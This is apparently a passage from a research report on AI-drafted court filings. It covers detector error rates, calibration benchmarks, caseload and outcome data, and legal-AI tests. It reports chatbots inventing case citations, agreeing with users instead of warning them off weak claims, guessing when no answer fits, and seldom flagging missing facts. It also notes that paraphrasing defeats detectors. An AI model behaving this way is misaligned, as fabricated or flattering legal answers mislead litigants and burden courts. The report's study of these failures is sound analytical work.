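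The correction barely changes the estimate when both error rates are this low. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the estimated true share falls to 14.3% (0.13 divided by 0.912). The table also includes a case in which the detector misses half of all AI-written complaints.

| True share if the detector flags 18% | Misses 3.8% of AI text | Misses 50% of AI text |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 0.125% | 18.6% | 35.8% |
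| False-positive rate of 5% | 14.3% | 28.9% |

A 5% false-positive rate does not fit the data. It would have produced about 40 flags in the 800 early complaints, and correcting the 1.0% figure for 2023 for it would give a true share below zero. The false-negative rate is much less certain, because Shah and Levy had no set of complaints they knew to be AI-written. If Pangram misses a lot of AI text in legal documents, the true share could be well above 18%.

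Error rates matter even more when someone uses a detector to accuse a particular author. At a 5% false-positive rate, nearly a quarter of the complaints flagged in 2026 would contain no AI text. At Shah and Levy's much lower rate, that share would be under 1% in 2026 but about one in eight in 2023, when so few complaints contained AI text that even rare errors would make up a large share of the flags.

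Justice Department lawyers ran defense filings in a Texas criminal case through the AI detector Pangram and told the court that the case had become "defense by ChatGPT," according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. Pangram was probably right, since the defense lawyers said they had used AI tools under time pressure and some of their filings had disclosed it. If an author denied using AI, a judge would need to know how often the detector wrongly flags that kind of document, but nobody has published that rate for most kinds of court documents.

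### A measure for self-represented complaints

Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 of their complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025. All came from civil rights cases or cases in the "other statutes" category, where self-representation had risen most. Cohen-Sasson used three text features that anyone can calculate, rather than a commercial detector.

One feature is variation in sentence length. People tend to vary it more than chatbots do, so low variation counts as a sign of AI. Another is how often the complaint uses words that are much more common in AI writing than in human writing ("delve" became the best-known example after researchers noticed it spreading through scientific papers). The third feature is variety of vocabulary. A program calculates the proportion of distinct words in, say, the first 50 words, then in words 2 to 51, and so on to the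 end, and averages the results. AI text tends to repeat words less than human text does, so high variety counts as a sign of AI.

Cohen-Sasson ranks the complaints on each feature and combines the three ranks into a score. If each rank runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the most AI-like, the maximum score is 3. The measure flags complaints that score above 2.25, meaning their average rank is above the 75th percentile. For example, a complaint with ranks of 0.80 for even sentences, 0.90 for AI vocabulary and 0.60 for variety scores 2.30, so it is flagged.

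Some people wrote like this before chatbots existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts the share of older complaints that score above the threshold. From ChatGPT's release to September 2025, the resulting increase averaged 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely. It averaged 4.3 points among those written on court forms, where the printed wording leaves less room for a chatbot's prose.

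The 13.9% figure is the increase over the earlier level, so the total share of flagged complaints is higher. Among freely written complaints in cases that had ended, the measure flagged 406 of 2,317, or 17.5%. If the earlier level was the same for these cases, about a fifth of the flagged complaints would have crossed the threshold without AI. The measure is therefore much less reliable for judging a single complaint than for tracking change over time.

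None of the three features changed much on its own. In freely written complaints, variation in sentence length fell by 5.8%, AI vocabulary rose by 5.8% and variety of vocabulary rose by 1.0%. The better evidence is that the features now occur together more often. The share of complaints that pass the 75th percentile on all three rose from 2.1% to 8.3%. That share was 1.33 times what chance would produce if the features were unrelated before ChatGPT, and 2.60 times afterwards. Gradual changes in how people write could shift each feature separately, but a chatbot would change all three in the same document.

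The increase appears whether the cutoff is 2.00 (15.4 points) or 2.50 (10.3 points). Cohen-Sasson also finds a correlation above 0.9 between the quarterly share of flagged complaints and ChatGPT's number of weekly users. This adds little evidence, because almost any two things that grow steadily over three years will correlate strongly.

Among freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, flagged complaints have a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the rest. Flagged complaints also come more often from people who had not appeared in the sample before (79%, compared with 70% of unflagged complaints), which makes it unlikely that a few habitual litigants account for most of the AI writing. Plaintiffs with fee waivers were about equally common in both groups.

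### Calibrating detectors on fabricated citations

Both federal studies could check their methods against complaints from before ChatGPT, which people wrote without chatbots. Neither had a set of complaints known to be written with AI's help, so neither could measure how many such complaints its method misses. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and RegLab found a way to build such a set for their paper *Detection Objection*, which they summarized in November 2026.

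The Stanford team built a benchmark, or standard test, called PhantomDocket from comparison documents and filings that judges had criticized for citing cases that do not exist. The criticized filings came from a public database of such decisions kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. A person working alone is unlikely to make up a realistic case name, volume and page number, so a fabricated citation is strong evidence that a chatbot was involved. PhantomDocket contains nearly 1,000 filings with fake citations, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Stanford HAI reports that existing detectors, including Pangram, either failed to detect the AI text in court filings automatically or needed extensive tuning to do so. This is a reason to take the right-hand column of the error table above seriously.

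The team's calibration method, ScoreMix, estimates the share of AI writing in a batch of complaints. It compares the detector's scores for the batch with its scores for two reference groups, filings with fabricated citations and filings from before ChatGPT, and estimates what share of the batch resembles the first group. The logic is the same as in the correction formula, but the error rates come from court papers. As an invented example, suppose a detector gives high scores to 80% of the fabricated-citation filings and 10% of the older ones. If 45% of new complaints get high scores, then about half of them resemble the fabricated-citation filings, because an even mix of the two groups would produce 45%.

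Researchers had already used this kind of estimate on other collections of text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a 2024 study of peer reviews submitted to AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. The study found that a language model had probably written or heavily altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

The Stanford team applied its method to complaints from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco and notes that the figure excludes debt collection cases.

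Focal News reports that the share of self-represented people's complaints with signs of AI in Santa Clara County rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while about a third of lawyers' complaints had them too. If self-represented people filed about one in ten of the complaints, these numbers are consistent with an overall share of just over a third. Lawyers would then have filed about four in five of the complaints with signs of AI, even though they use it less.

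The 72% figure is far above the 13.9% that Cohen-Sasson found for self-represented plaintiffs in federal court. Timing explains some of the gap, because Cohen-Sasson's data end in September 2025 and the average includes the early years, when use was low. The measure also counts only complaints with an unusually strong AI style. In the Ninth Circuit, the group of western states that includes California, it flagged just 15% of freely written complaints, one of the lowest rates in the country. It is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the courts and how much from the methods.

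Method alone can produce differences that large. The Stanford team found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings, so AI drafting could look either unusual or nearly universal. Researchers can use the two reference groups to choose settings that flag few complaints from before ChatGPT and miss few filings with fabricated citations.

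PhantomDocket has its own bias, because its AI examples come from people who filed invented cases and got caught. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's draft and checks the citations may produce a complaint closer to those from before ChatGPT, and ScoreMix would tend to leave it out of the AI share. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative. But the 72% figure could also be too high. If self-represented people wrote most of the filings with fabricated citations, a detector calibrated on those filings might partly respond to amateur legal writing. The comparison documents should reduce this risk, and such an error cannot explain the rise from 19% in 2024, because self-represented people were amateurs then too.

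### Objections to detection

Jason Tashea, who also disputes that AI caused the rise in filings, argues in his Georgetown Law response that AI detectors give "a limited signal, not a verdict." He criticizes Shah and Levy for using a commercial detector whose workings outsiders can't inspect, and for relying on a test of its accuracy that included no legal documents.

The complaints from before 2023 answer half of this objection. They show that Pangram very rarely flags a human-written federal complaint, however the detector works internally, but not how much AI text it misses. PhantomDocket measures that for state courts, and the Stanford results support Tashea's suspicion that general detectors do badly on legal text without adjustment. Pangram's main problem in those results was missing AI text, though, which gives no reason to think that Shah and Levy's 18% is too high.

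Tashea also cites Stanford research showing that detectors disproportionately flag the work of non-native English speakers, many of whom represent themselves. This is probably because people writing in a second language use simpler sentences and more common words, and detectors may flag such predictable text as AI-written. Lawyers probably wrote most of Shah and Levy's sample, so this bias could affect only a small part of it. A low false-positive rate in that sample therefore does not prove that Pangram is fair to self-represented immigrants.

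When measuring trends, subtracting an earlier baseline removes most of the error from wrongly flagging non-native writers, because a method that makes this mistake in complaints from 2025 also makes it in those from 2019. This works only if non-native writers make up about the same share of litigants in both periods. The wave of immigration suits in Vermont suggests that their share may have grown in some courts, but it would have to grow enormously to produce increases as large as those in Santa Clara. The bias is much more serious when a judge or an opponent runs one person's complaint through a detector, because there is no earlier share to subtract, and neither Shah and Levy's baseline nor ScoreMix protects that person.

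Finally, he objects that detectors are easy to fool. He cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, and others in which mixing human and AI writing made detection less accurate. The 4.6% figure comes from a 2023 test of DetectGPT, an early detector that measures how predictable text is, and Pangram may do better. But many litigants probably edit what a chatbot gives them or combine it with their own account of events, and complaints from before 2023 cannot show how often a detector misses such text. The Stanford calibration helps somewhat because it uses papers people actually filed, with whatever edits they made, but it leaves out careful users whose citations were all real.

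Missed AI text makes the estimates too low, so it does not weaken the finding that AI drafting is common. But it does make future change harder to measure. KQED quotes the Stanford researchers as expecting detection to get harder "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style." If that happens, the flagged share could level off or fall while actual use keeps growing. Researchers would have to keep adding recent filings with known AI use to their benchmarks, but such filings will become rarer if chatbots stop inventing cases.

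### Whether AI caused the lawsuit, or made it worse

Even a perfect detector would not show whether a lawsuit exists because of AI. Some people who draft with a chatbot would have written a complaint anyway, so their cases add to the flagged share without adding to the number of lawsuits. This is probably true of most of the lawyers' complaints flagged in Santa Clara, since lawyers could already write complaints without AI. A detector would also miss some lawsuits that AI did cause. For example, a tenant might learn from a chatbot that she has a claim and then fill in the court's form in her own words.

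The detection results make it harder to argue that the rise in self-represented filings has nothing to do with AI. If the detectors had found almost no AI text in recent complaints, that would have been strong evidence against the AI explanation. But the high share among self-represented people in Santa Clara would be expected whether chatbots are bringing new people to court or the same people have only changed how they write.

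A flag also doesn't show that a complaint is bad. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who did not work on the study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality." Dan Ho, who co-wrote the study, thinks AI could improve complaints from people with little other access to legal knowledge. He also worries that it can produce an unreliable argument even when every case it cites is real. A detector can't distinguish the improved complaints from the unreliable ones. The extra citations in Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints are also ambiguous evidence of quality, because the measure counts legal citations without checking whether they exist or support the claim.

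Comparing how flagged and unflagged cases end also does not show whether AI writing affects the outcome, because the two groups may start with different claims, as people with and without lawyers may. Cohen-Sasson's flagged complaints came more often from apparent first-time litigants, and some of them may be weak claims that nobody would have filed without a chatbot. Researchers could separate the effect of the writing from that of the claim by assigning AI help at random.

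## Workload and outcomes of cases brought without a lawyer

Court records show that self-represented cases now involve far more activity after the complaint than they did before chatbots, but they still take about as long and end in much the same ways.

### Activity inside the cases

A court's docket has one entry for each motion, response, order or scheduled hearing in a case. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries from PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, to individual cases. Only 54 of the 94 districts publish complete data, but they handle about 80% of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party. The table compares cases filed between April and June 2025 with the average before ChatGPT. It counts entries from the first 180 days of each case and uses the same "simple" and "complex" groups as the filing statistics.

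| Docket entries in the first 180 days | Before AI | April–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per case, self-represented | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Per case, self-represented, simple | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Per case, self-represented, complex | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Per case, lawyers on both sides | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |
| Per court each quarter, self-represented, simple | 802 | 2,234 | +179% |
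| Per court each quarter, self-represented, complex | 227 | 413 | +82% |

The last two rows combined rise from 1,029 entries per court to 2,647, an increase of 157% (158% in Shah and Levy's unrounded data).

The filing counts offer a rough check on this total. Self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, so total entries should have grown by a factor of

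$$\frac{41{,}490}{23{,}210} \times \frac{23.3}{16.9} \approx 1.79 \times 1.38 \approx 2.47$$

That is growth of 147%, a little short of 158%. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because the filing counts cover the whole country over a full fiscal year, against an average that goes back to 2005, while the docket figures cover 54 districts in one quarter, against a baseline that starts in 2017. Starting from the 2022 count of 22,234 cases instead gives a product of 2.57, or growth of 157%, which matches almost exactly, though partly by chance. On either calculation, the larger number of cases accounts for more of the growth than the extra activity in each case.

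Docket entries are a crude measure of work, because a one-line change of address counts the same as a sixty-page motion. One motion can produce four entries (the motion, the response, the reply and the judge's order), so the 6.4 additional entries per case may come from only two more motions. Shah and Levy do not separate the entries by who made them, and some certainly came from opposing lawyers and judges.

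Still, the increase is probably real. If clerks had started recording more events, entries should have risen in complex cases too, but they hardly did. The rise in entries per case also appeared only in 2025, two years after filings began to climb. Shah and Levy attribute this delay to the time people take to adopt a new technology.

Self-represented cases account for less of the courts' extra work than the percentages suggest. Applying the averages in the table to national filings gives roughly 570,000 more entries a year from self-represented cases than before AI, and about 1.1 million more from cases with lawyers on both sides. These estimates are loose because they extrapolate a full year from one quarter's figures. But they support part of Jason Tashea's complaint, in his Georgetown Law response, that describing people without lawyers as a "burden" understates everyone else's responsibility.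 Lawyers also use AI to draft, and they file many more cases. However, an entry in a self-represented case may take a judge longer because judges have a duty to construe those filings liberally.

### How long the cases last

The length of recent cases is hard to measure because the slow ones have not ended yet, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. Shah and Levy illustrate it with a court where half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18, and where the data stop on December 31, 2025. All the cases filed in 2020 have ended, and they lasted 12 months on average. Of the cases filed in early 2025, only the 6-month ones have ended, so the average for finished cases is 6 months. Comparing the two averages would make the court seem twice as fast in 2025, even though its cases take as long as before.

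Their solution is to give every case the same amount of time. They choose a window, usually 180 days, drop all cases filed less than 180 days before the data stop, and calculate

$$\text{share resolved} = \frac{\text{remaining cases that ended within 180 days}}{\text{all remaining cases}}$$

In the example, the share is one half in both years (treating 6 months as 180 days), so the false speed-up disappears. However, a 180-day window leaves out whatever happens to a case afterwards.

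By this measure, self-represented cases filed in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 ended at the same pace as those filed from 2015 to 2019. The pace slowed during the pandemic and had recovered by late 2021. Windows of 90 and 365 days give similar results, although the 365-day window excludes all cases filed in 2025, when activity per case rose most.

The share of cases resolved might stay the same if judges were dismissing more weak cases quickly while the others moved more slowly. An increase from 18 months to two years in the time some cases take would also not show up in any of these windows.

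### How the cases end

Shah and Levy also looked at how the cases that finished within 180 days ended.

| Outcome within 180 days | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Judgment against the self-represented party | 19% | 13% |
| Judgment for the self-represented party | under 1% | under 1% |

The figure in the last row is lower than the 4% win rate Mitchell Levy found for earlier decades, mainly because it is a share of all cases that ended quickly, including settlements and dismissals, while his is a share of final judgments.

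Tashea sees a possible improvement in these numbers because adverse judgments against self-represented people fell by 6 percentage points and settlements rose by 3. But he leaves out dismissals, which also rose by 3 points and are usually defeats for a plaintiff. Dismissals and adverse judgments together fell only from 79% to 76%.

Even the fall in adverse judgments may come from a shift in the data from self-represented defendants towards self-represented plaintiffs. In Shah and Levy's counts, cases where only the defendant lacked a lawyer made up about 19% of self-represented cases between 2015 and 2022, but 9% in 2025. A defendant who never responds usually loses by default, which counts as an adverse judgment, while a plaintiff with a weak case is more likely to have it dismissed. If, for example, half of the defendants' cases and a tenth of the plaintiffs' cases ended in an adverse judgment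 in both periods, the shift alone would lower the overall share from 17.6% to 13.6%.

The number of settlements gives Tashea a stronger argument. Before generative AI, self-represented parties settled about 390 cases per quarter within 180 days, and by mid-2025 they settled more than 900. Cohen-Sasson similarly argues that if more people sue and the win rate stays the same, more people will win. The records do not include the settlement amounts.

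### Why AI-flagged complaints do worse

Cohen-Sasson's comparison is less favorable to AI. It covers civil rights and other statutory cases that began after ChatGPT's release with a freely written complaint and had already ended. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the 406 cases whose complaints were flagged for AI-like style, compared with 53.6% of the 1,911 others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered the complaint (47.8% versus 39.0%).

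This is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes barely changed, because they compare all self-represented cases in two periods, while Cohen-Sasson compares two groups within the later period. Flagged complaints were only 17.5% of Cohen-Sasson's sample. Combining the two groups' dismissal rates in those proportions gives 54.9%, which is 1.3 points above the rate for unflagged complaints alone. A difference of that size would be hard to see in national figures. People with weak cases who would have sued anyway may also now be using chatbots to write their complaints. Flagged complaints would then be dismissed more often even if AI had no effect on the overall dismissal rate.

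Right-censoring may also explain part of the gap. Cohen-Sasson counted only cases that had ended and did not follow cases for a fixed period. About a quarter of the cases filed since ChatGPT's release were still open. AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are more recent on average than unflagged ones. Recent cases that have ended are disproportionately ones that judges dismissed quickly, which would make the flagged group look worse. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that right-censoring affects these results. Comparing complaints filed in the same quarter and tracking each for the same number of days would remove most of the problem.

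Law360 Pulse reports win rates of 6.4% for AI-flagged cases (3 of 47) and 8.4% for the rest (28 of 333). Little can be concluded from these rates, because they cover only the few cases with a clear judgment for one side, and one more win would have put the flagged cases ahead.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the dismissal gap, if it is real. Chatbots are better at adding legal language and citations than at drawing out the particular facts that make a claim plausible. They also make complaints easier to write, so the effort no longer stops weak cases. A lawyer might have warned that a case was not worth bringing, but chatbots tend to agree with their users. Cohen-Sasson's data cannot separate these explanations.

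Kim (2026) interviewed Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who handles settlement talks, for *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*. A plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store asked for $700,000, far more than the case was worth, and seemed embarrassed when Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT. Goddard had to explain the law before suggesting a lower amount. A litigant who overestimates a claim this much may turn down a reasonable offer and end up with nothing.

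### Who files AI-flagged complaints

Inexperience could also contribute to the gap, because apparent first-time filers wrote a larger share of the flagged complaints than of the others. Cohen-Sasson's sample starts in fiscal 2018 and covers only two categories of case, so some of these people had probably sued before in another kind of case or in a state court. But the sample's limits are unlikely to explain the larger share. Flagged complaints tend to be later, so their authors' names could have appeared in more earlier complaints, which should make these authors look less like first-time filers.

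Fee waivers, which expose a complaint to early screening, explain little of the gap in early endings. Judges had waived the fee in 27.3% of flagged cases and 24.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if every case with a waiver ended early and no other case did, the difference in waivers would account for only 2.9 points of the 8.8-point gap.

Women may be slightly more common among plaintiffs whose complaints were flagged. Software that guesses gender from names classified 19.7% of these plaintiffs as female, compared with 15.0% of the others. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and a looser rule for classifying ambiguous names gave a similar result. Differences by location are clearer. The measure flagged a third of freely written complaints in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado and Oklahoma, compared with 15% in the Ninth.

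### What judges say

Docket data do not show how long a judge spends on each filing, so the best available evidence is what judges report. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she is seeing "better-drafted pleadings" and gets through motions drafted with AI faster than those litigants write themselves, some of which are handwritten and barely legible. She checks the AI-drafted motions carefully because some contain errors and invented cases, but she generally understands their arguments better. She also said that self-represented litigants used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence, but now they answer confidently after rehearsing with a chatbot.

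Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York, has also seen better pleadings and "more informed responses to motions to dismiss," according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). However, she recalled a brief that at first seemed to make good sense but cited nonexistent cases. She had to check it before she could tell it was unreliable, which took longer than spotting the weaknesses in a clumsy brief.

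Federal judges and legal experts say self-represented cases are flooding overloaded dockets, the ABA Journal reports. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote when dismissing one suit that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to sift through them. Judges quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* say that invented citations take time away from more pressing matters. Jennifer Bailey, a retired Florida state judge, said in a webinar covered by Thomson Reuters that self-representation has long been a "huge stressor for judges and courts", but that AI is the first chance in her lifetime to improve access to justice on a large scale.

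These accounts can all be true, because papers can become easier to read even as their number grows. With 38% more entries per case, the average entry would have to take 28% less time for a case to need no more work than before. With 158% more entries per court, the average entry would have to take 61% less time for the total workload to stay the same. Braswell's experience makes a 28% reduction plausible for some papers. A 61% reduction is much greater than any of these judges has described, and it would have to apply to orders and hearings as well as motions.

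A few judges who talk to reporters or speak at conferences are not a representative sample. Braswell uses AI to vet court documents, so she may be more comfortable with it than most of her colleagues. Judges also usually have to infer AI use from a filing's style or mistakes, so they may credit the litigant for a careful AI-assisted brief or blame AI for a bad one written without it. No published study has asked a random sample of judges to record how long they spend on such filings.

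Court staff have said even less in public. The Minnesota court attorney whom Tashea cites noticed more filings but did not say how many extra hours they took. A survey of clerks' offices would be useful because clerks receive all these filings and answer filers' questions.

### What opposing lawyers say

Lawyers who defend companies are the most vocal. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) covers homeowners' suits against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments. Jonathan Kolodziej, who defends servicers, dates the change to 2024 and has seen a litigant file a 25-page response to a motion within 20 minutes. *Jonathan Kolodziej Quoted in National Mortgage News on Rise of AI-Generated Lawsuits* (Bradley, 2026) reports that he called this an extreme example. Loren Coe, another defense lawyer, said that a determined self-represented opponent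 "can be time consuming and difficult," a remark repeated in *Coe Discusses Surge of AI-Generated Lawsuits in Mortgage Servicing* (Stinson, 2026).

Some of the costs are on record because lawyers have asked judges to make the other side pay them. Strom reports that in a California case, Arnold & Porter sought more than $210,000 for time spent looking up invented citations and responding to what the judge called "bad faith" litigation, and won just over $66,000. The dispute was exceptional, and the plaintiff said he was training other people to sue with AI. In Oklahoma, a school district sought $7,000 over one motion that cited fictitious cases, and the judge fined the plaintiff $500.

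Defense lawyers have an interest in how courts and clients see the problem, because they want judges to sanction their opponents and their firms use articles like Lee's to advertise their experience to potential corporate clients. They also see only cases in which someone has sued their clients. Their accounts of particular filings are probably accurate, since anyone can check the docket, but the accounts are weak evidence of how common such behavior is.

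Employers' lawyers also gave Bloomberg Government some evidence that AI helps plaintiffs. They said litigants use chatbots to file many papers and complex requests for documents, which lengthens cases and raises their settlement value. An employer that expects to spend $40,000 getting a weak case dismissed may prefer to pay $10,000 to settle it. This could have contributed to the small rise in settlements, but workers with strong claims would gain the same bargaining power, and court records don't show whether a settled claim was weak or strong.

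Nan Zhong, who sued four universities after they rejected his son, told Law360 Pulse that AI helps him find legal errors in the other side's papers and had helped him partly defeat a motion to dismiss.

### Claims that nobody would have filed before

The main gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show whether the new claims have merit. In 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, Joshua Levy describes a pool of potential complaints that has always existed, because people are constantly getting hurt at work or wronged in other ways. Chatbots have made it cheaper to turn those complaints into lawsuits. Nobody knows how many of the complaints in the pool had merit, because courts keep no record of lawsuits that were never filed.

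Judging roughly by Shah and Levy's counts, the additional self-represented cases filed since the arrival of AI do not look much weaker than earlier ones. Economists would expect them to be weaker on average, since people with strong cases had more reason to sue even when it was difficult. Between the years before AI and mid-2025, the number of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days grew by about 2,000 per quarter, and settlements grew by a little over 500. If the cases that people would have filed anyway ended as before, about a quarter of the additional ones settled, slightly more than the earlier rate of 20%. But some of the additional cases probably came from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and some defendants may have settled only to avoid the expense of responding.

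A dismissal does not prove that a claim was bad, either. James Tyminski, a defense lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski thinks that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something," and his opinion carries some weight because he represented the other side.

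Cohen-Sasson proposes having people directly assess the merits of a sample of complaints. Lawyers could do this without knowing which complaints the measure had flagged. However, they would see only the complaint, and a person without a lawyer may leave out a fact that would have won the case.

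## Tests of how well AI systems handle legal questions and citations

When Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked chatbots about federal court cases, between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the answers contained false or invented information. Commercial legal research tools, which look up real documents before they answer, later erred on 17% to 33% of queries, a range that Demir (2026) repeats in *Commit or Abstain?*

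Newer models invent far fewer cases. But their responses still often leave out part of the correct answer and rarely mention that an important fact is missing.

### Answers to legal research questions

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models give complete answers to 413 research questions written by practicing attorneys. Each question came with a list of points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average. Thirteen AI models could search the web and a free database of court opinions for up to three hours per question. An answer passed only if it made every point and its links led to the authorities it named.

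The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave passing answers to 42.9% of the questions, and the weakest, GPT-5.4-mini, to 12.6%. Without search tools, Opus gave passing answers to only 8.7%. All the models came out between February and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

A failed answer was often mostly right. Opus earned 85.4% of the available points, and a model with a 91% chance of making each of nine points would make all nine only 43% of the time. But in 29.5% of answers, the models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points, such as the main legal conclusion.

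Results also varied by area of law. The average pass rate was 44.2% in health law but 14.9% in family law, where people often have no lawyer. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes a proposal to focus limited testing money on subjects such as child custody and bankruptcy, because people are especially likely to ask ordinary chatbots about them.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding, with follow-up questions and a request to cite sources. About 30% of the claims by the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, were unsupported even with web search, and about 60% were without it, meaning that the cited source did not exist or did not back up the claim. These figures are averages over all four subjects, and only 250 of the questions were legal. Errors became more common later in the conversations because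 models built on their earlier mistakes, which is a concern for a litigant who works on a case with the same chatbot for weeks.

### How often models invent citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users. They modeled the tasks on real filings that had contained fabricated citations, then checked more than 8,000 citations in the drafts ChatGPT produced. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

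The rate of fabricated citations was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lower rate and 49% at the higher one. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and those cases are less famous, so they take longer to check.

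Models are more reliable on statutes than on court decisions. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the best of 33 models almost never cited a nonexistent section of a statute, even from memory. When given a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of the sections they cited, but small models that rarely or never used the tool invented up to 23.8%. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), OpenAI's o3 misstated or invented 66.9% of the precedents it mentioned but only 14.8% of the statutes. Models probably do better on statutes because a statute appears in many more documents than most court decisions do.

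All these rates depend on how complete the checker's database is. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checks the same AI-written text against two versions of a national legal registry built ten weeks apart. The measured fabrication rate was 15% to 21% with the first version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the second. Most of the apparent fabrications were real provisions missing from the first version. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by also checking Westlaw, a large commercial database.

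### Guessing when no case fits

A litigant may ask for a case that supports an argument when no such case exists. Demir tested models on a similar problem, using 5,314 passages from court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) came from that case. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer.

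Ordinary language models still wrongly picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, while Claude Haiku 5.5 made this error 81% of the time. Demir ran mostly small, cheap models with little time to reason, so larger ones might be more careful. But small models matter here because companies often provide them to users who don't pay.

One explanation is that developers usually score models on accuracy, which rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model should always guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. Guessing with a probability *p* of being right then pays only if

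$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If a false citation does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 83%.

Checking answers against a second model can catch some of the guesses. Demir used a cheap "decision model," which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, and accepted Gemini's answer only when the two agreed. This cut wrong holdings from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%, but it also raised the share of passages sent to a person for review even though the correct holding was available, from 3.0% to 12.7%. Unlike a law firm, which can give those passages to a junior lawyer, a self-represented litigant has to review them herself.

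### Clean questions and incomplete stories

Most of these tests don't measure whether a model can select and order the relevant facts and identify the legal issue, which is the part of legal work that people without lawyers find hardest. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks use questions for which an expert has already done this work. A good score therefore shows how well a model can reason for someone who already knows what to ask, which Lou and Shin call an upper bound on performance. Self-represented people need a lower bound, which would show how well the model does with the account they would type themselves.

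They argue that people without legal training describe their problems differently from lawyers, and that language models do worse with these descriptions. In a survey, federal judges and clerks commonly complained that self-represented filings left out information or buried important facts in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, laypeople were less effective than lawyers at reporting the relevant details of the same dispute. Language models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt, and in one study they assumed a missing detail without saying so 41.1% of the time.

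Lou and Shin worry most that a model will accept a user's mistaken premise and build on it. A tenant might ask a chatbot how to sue her landlord for breaking a verbal promise, believing that verbal agreements never count in court. If the chatbot accepts this belief, it may help her look for some other claim, while a lawyer would ask what the landlord promised and whether anyone heard it.

Better models could also widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because lawyers can supply the clean facts that let a stronger model reason well. A 2025 study found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they could not answer. A wider gap is plausible but unproven, since developers could also train models to notice missing facts.

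Their own experiment adds little. They added either typos or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. But the models were old by 2026, and even the mildest typo version had a typo every four words, which is much worse than most people's typing. The experiment did not test omitted facts or mistaken premises, which matter more to the argument.

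*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how models handle omitted facts. The researchers wrote two versions of a client's conversation with a lawyer for each of 432 real Chinese civil cases, one complete and one missing facts that had affected the judgment. In a preliminary test, three advanced models told users that important facts were missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. They simply predicted the verdict in 34.4% to 41.3% of cases.

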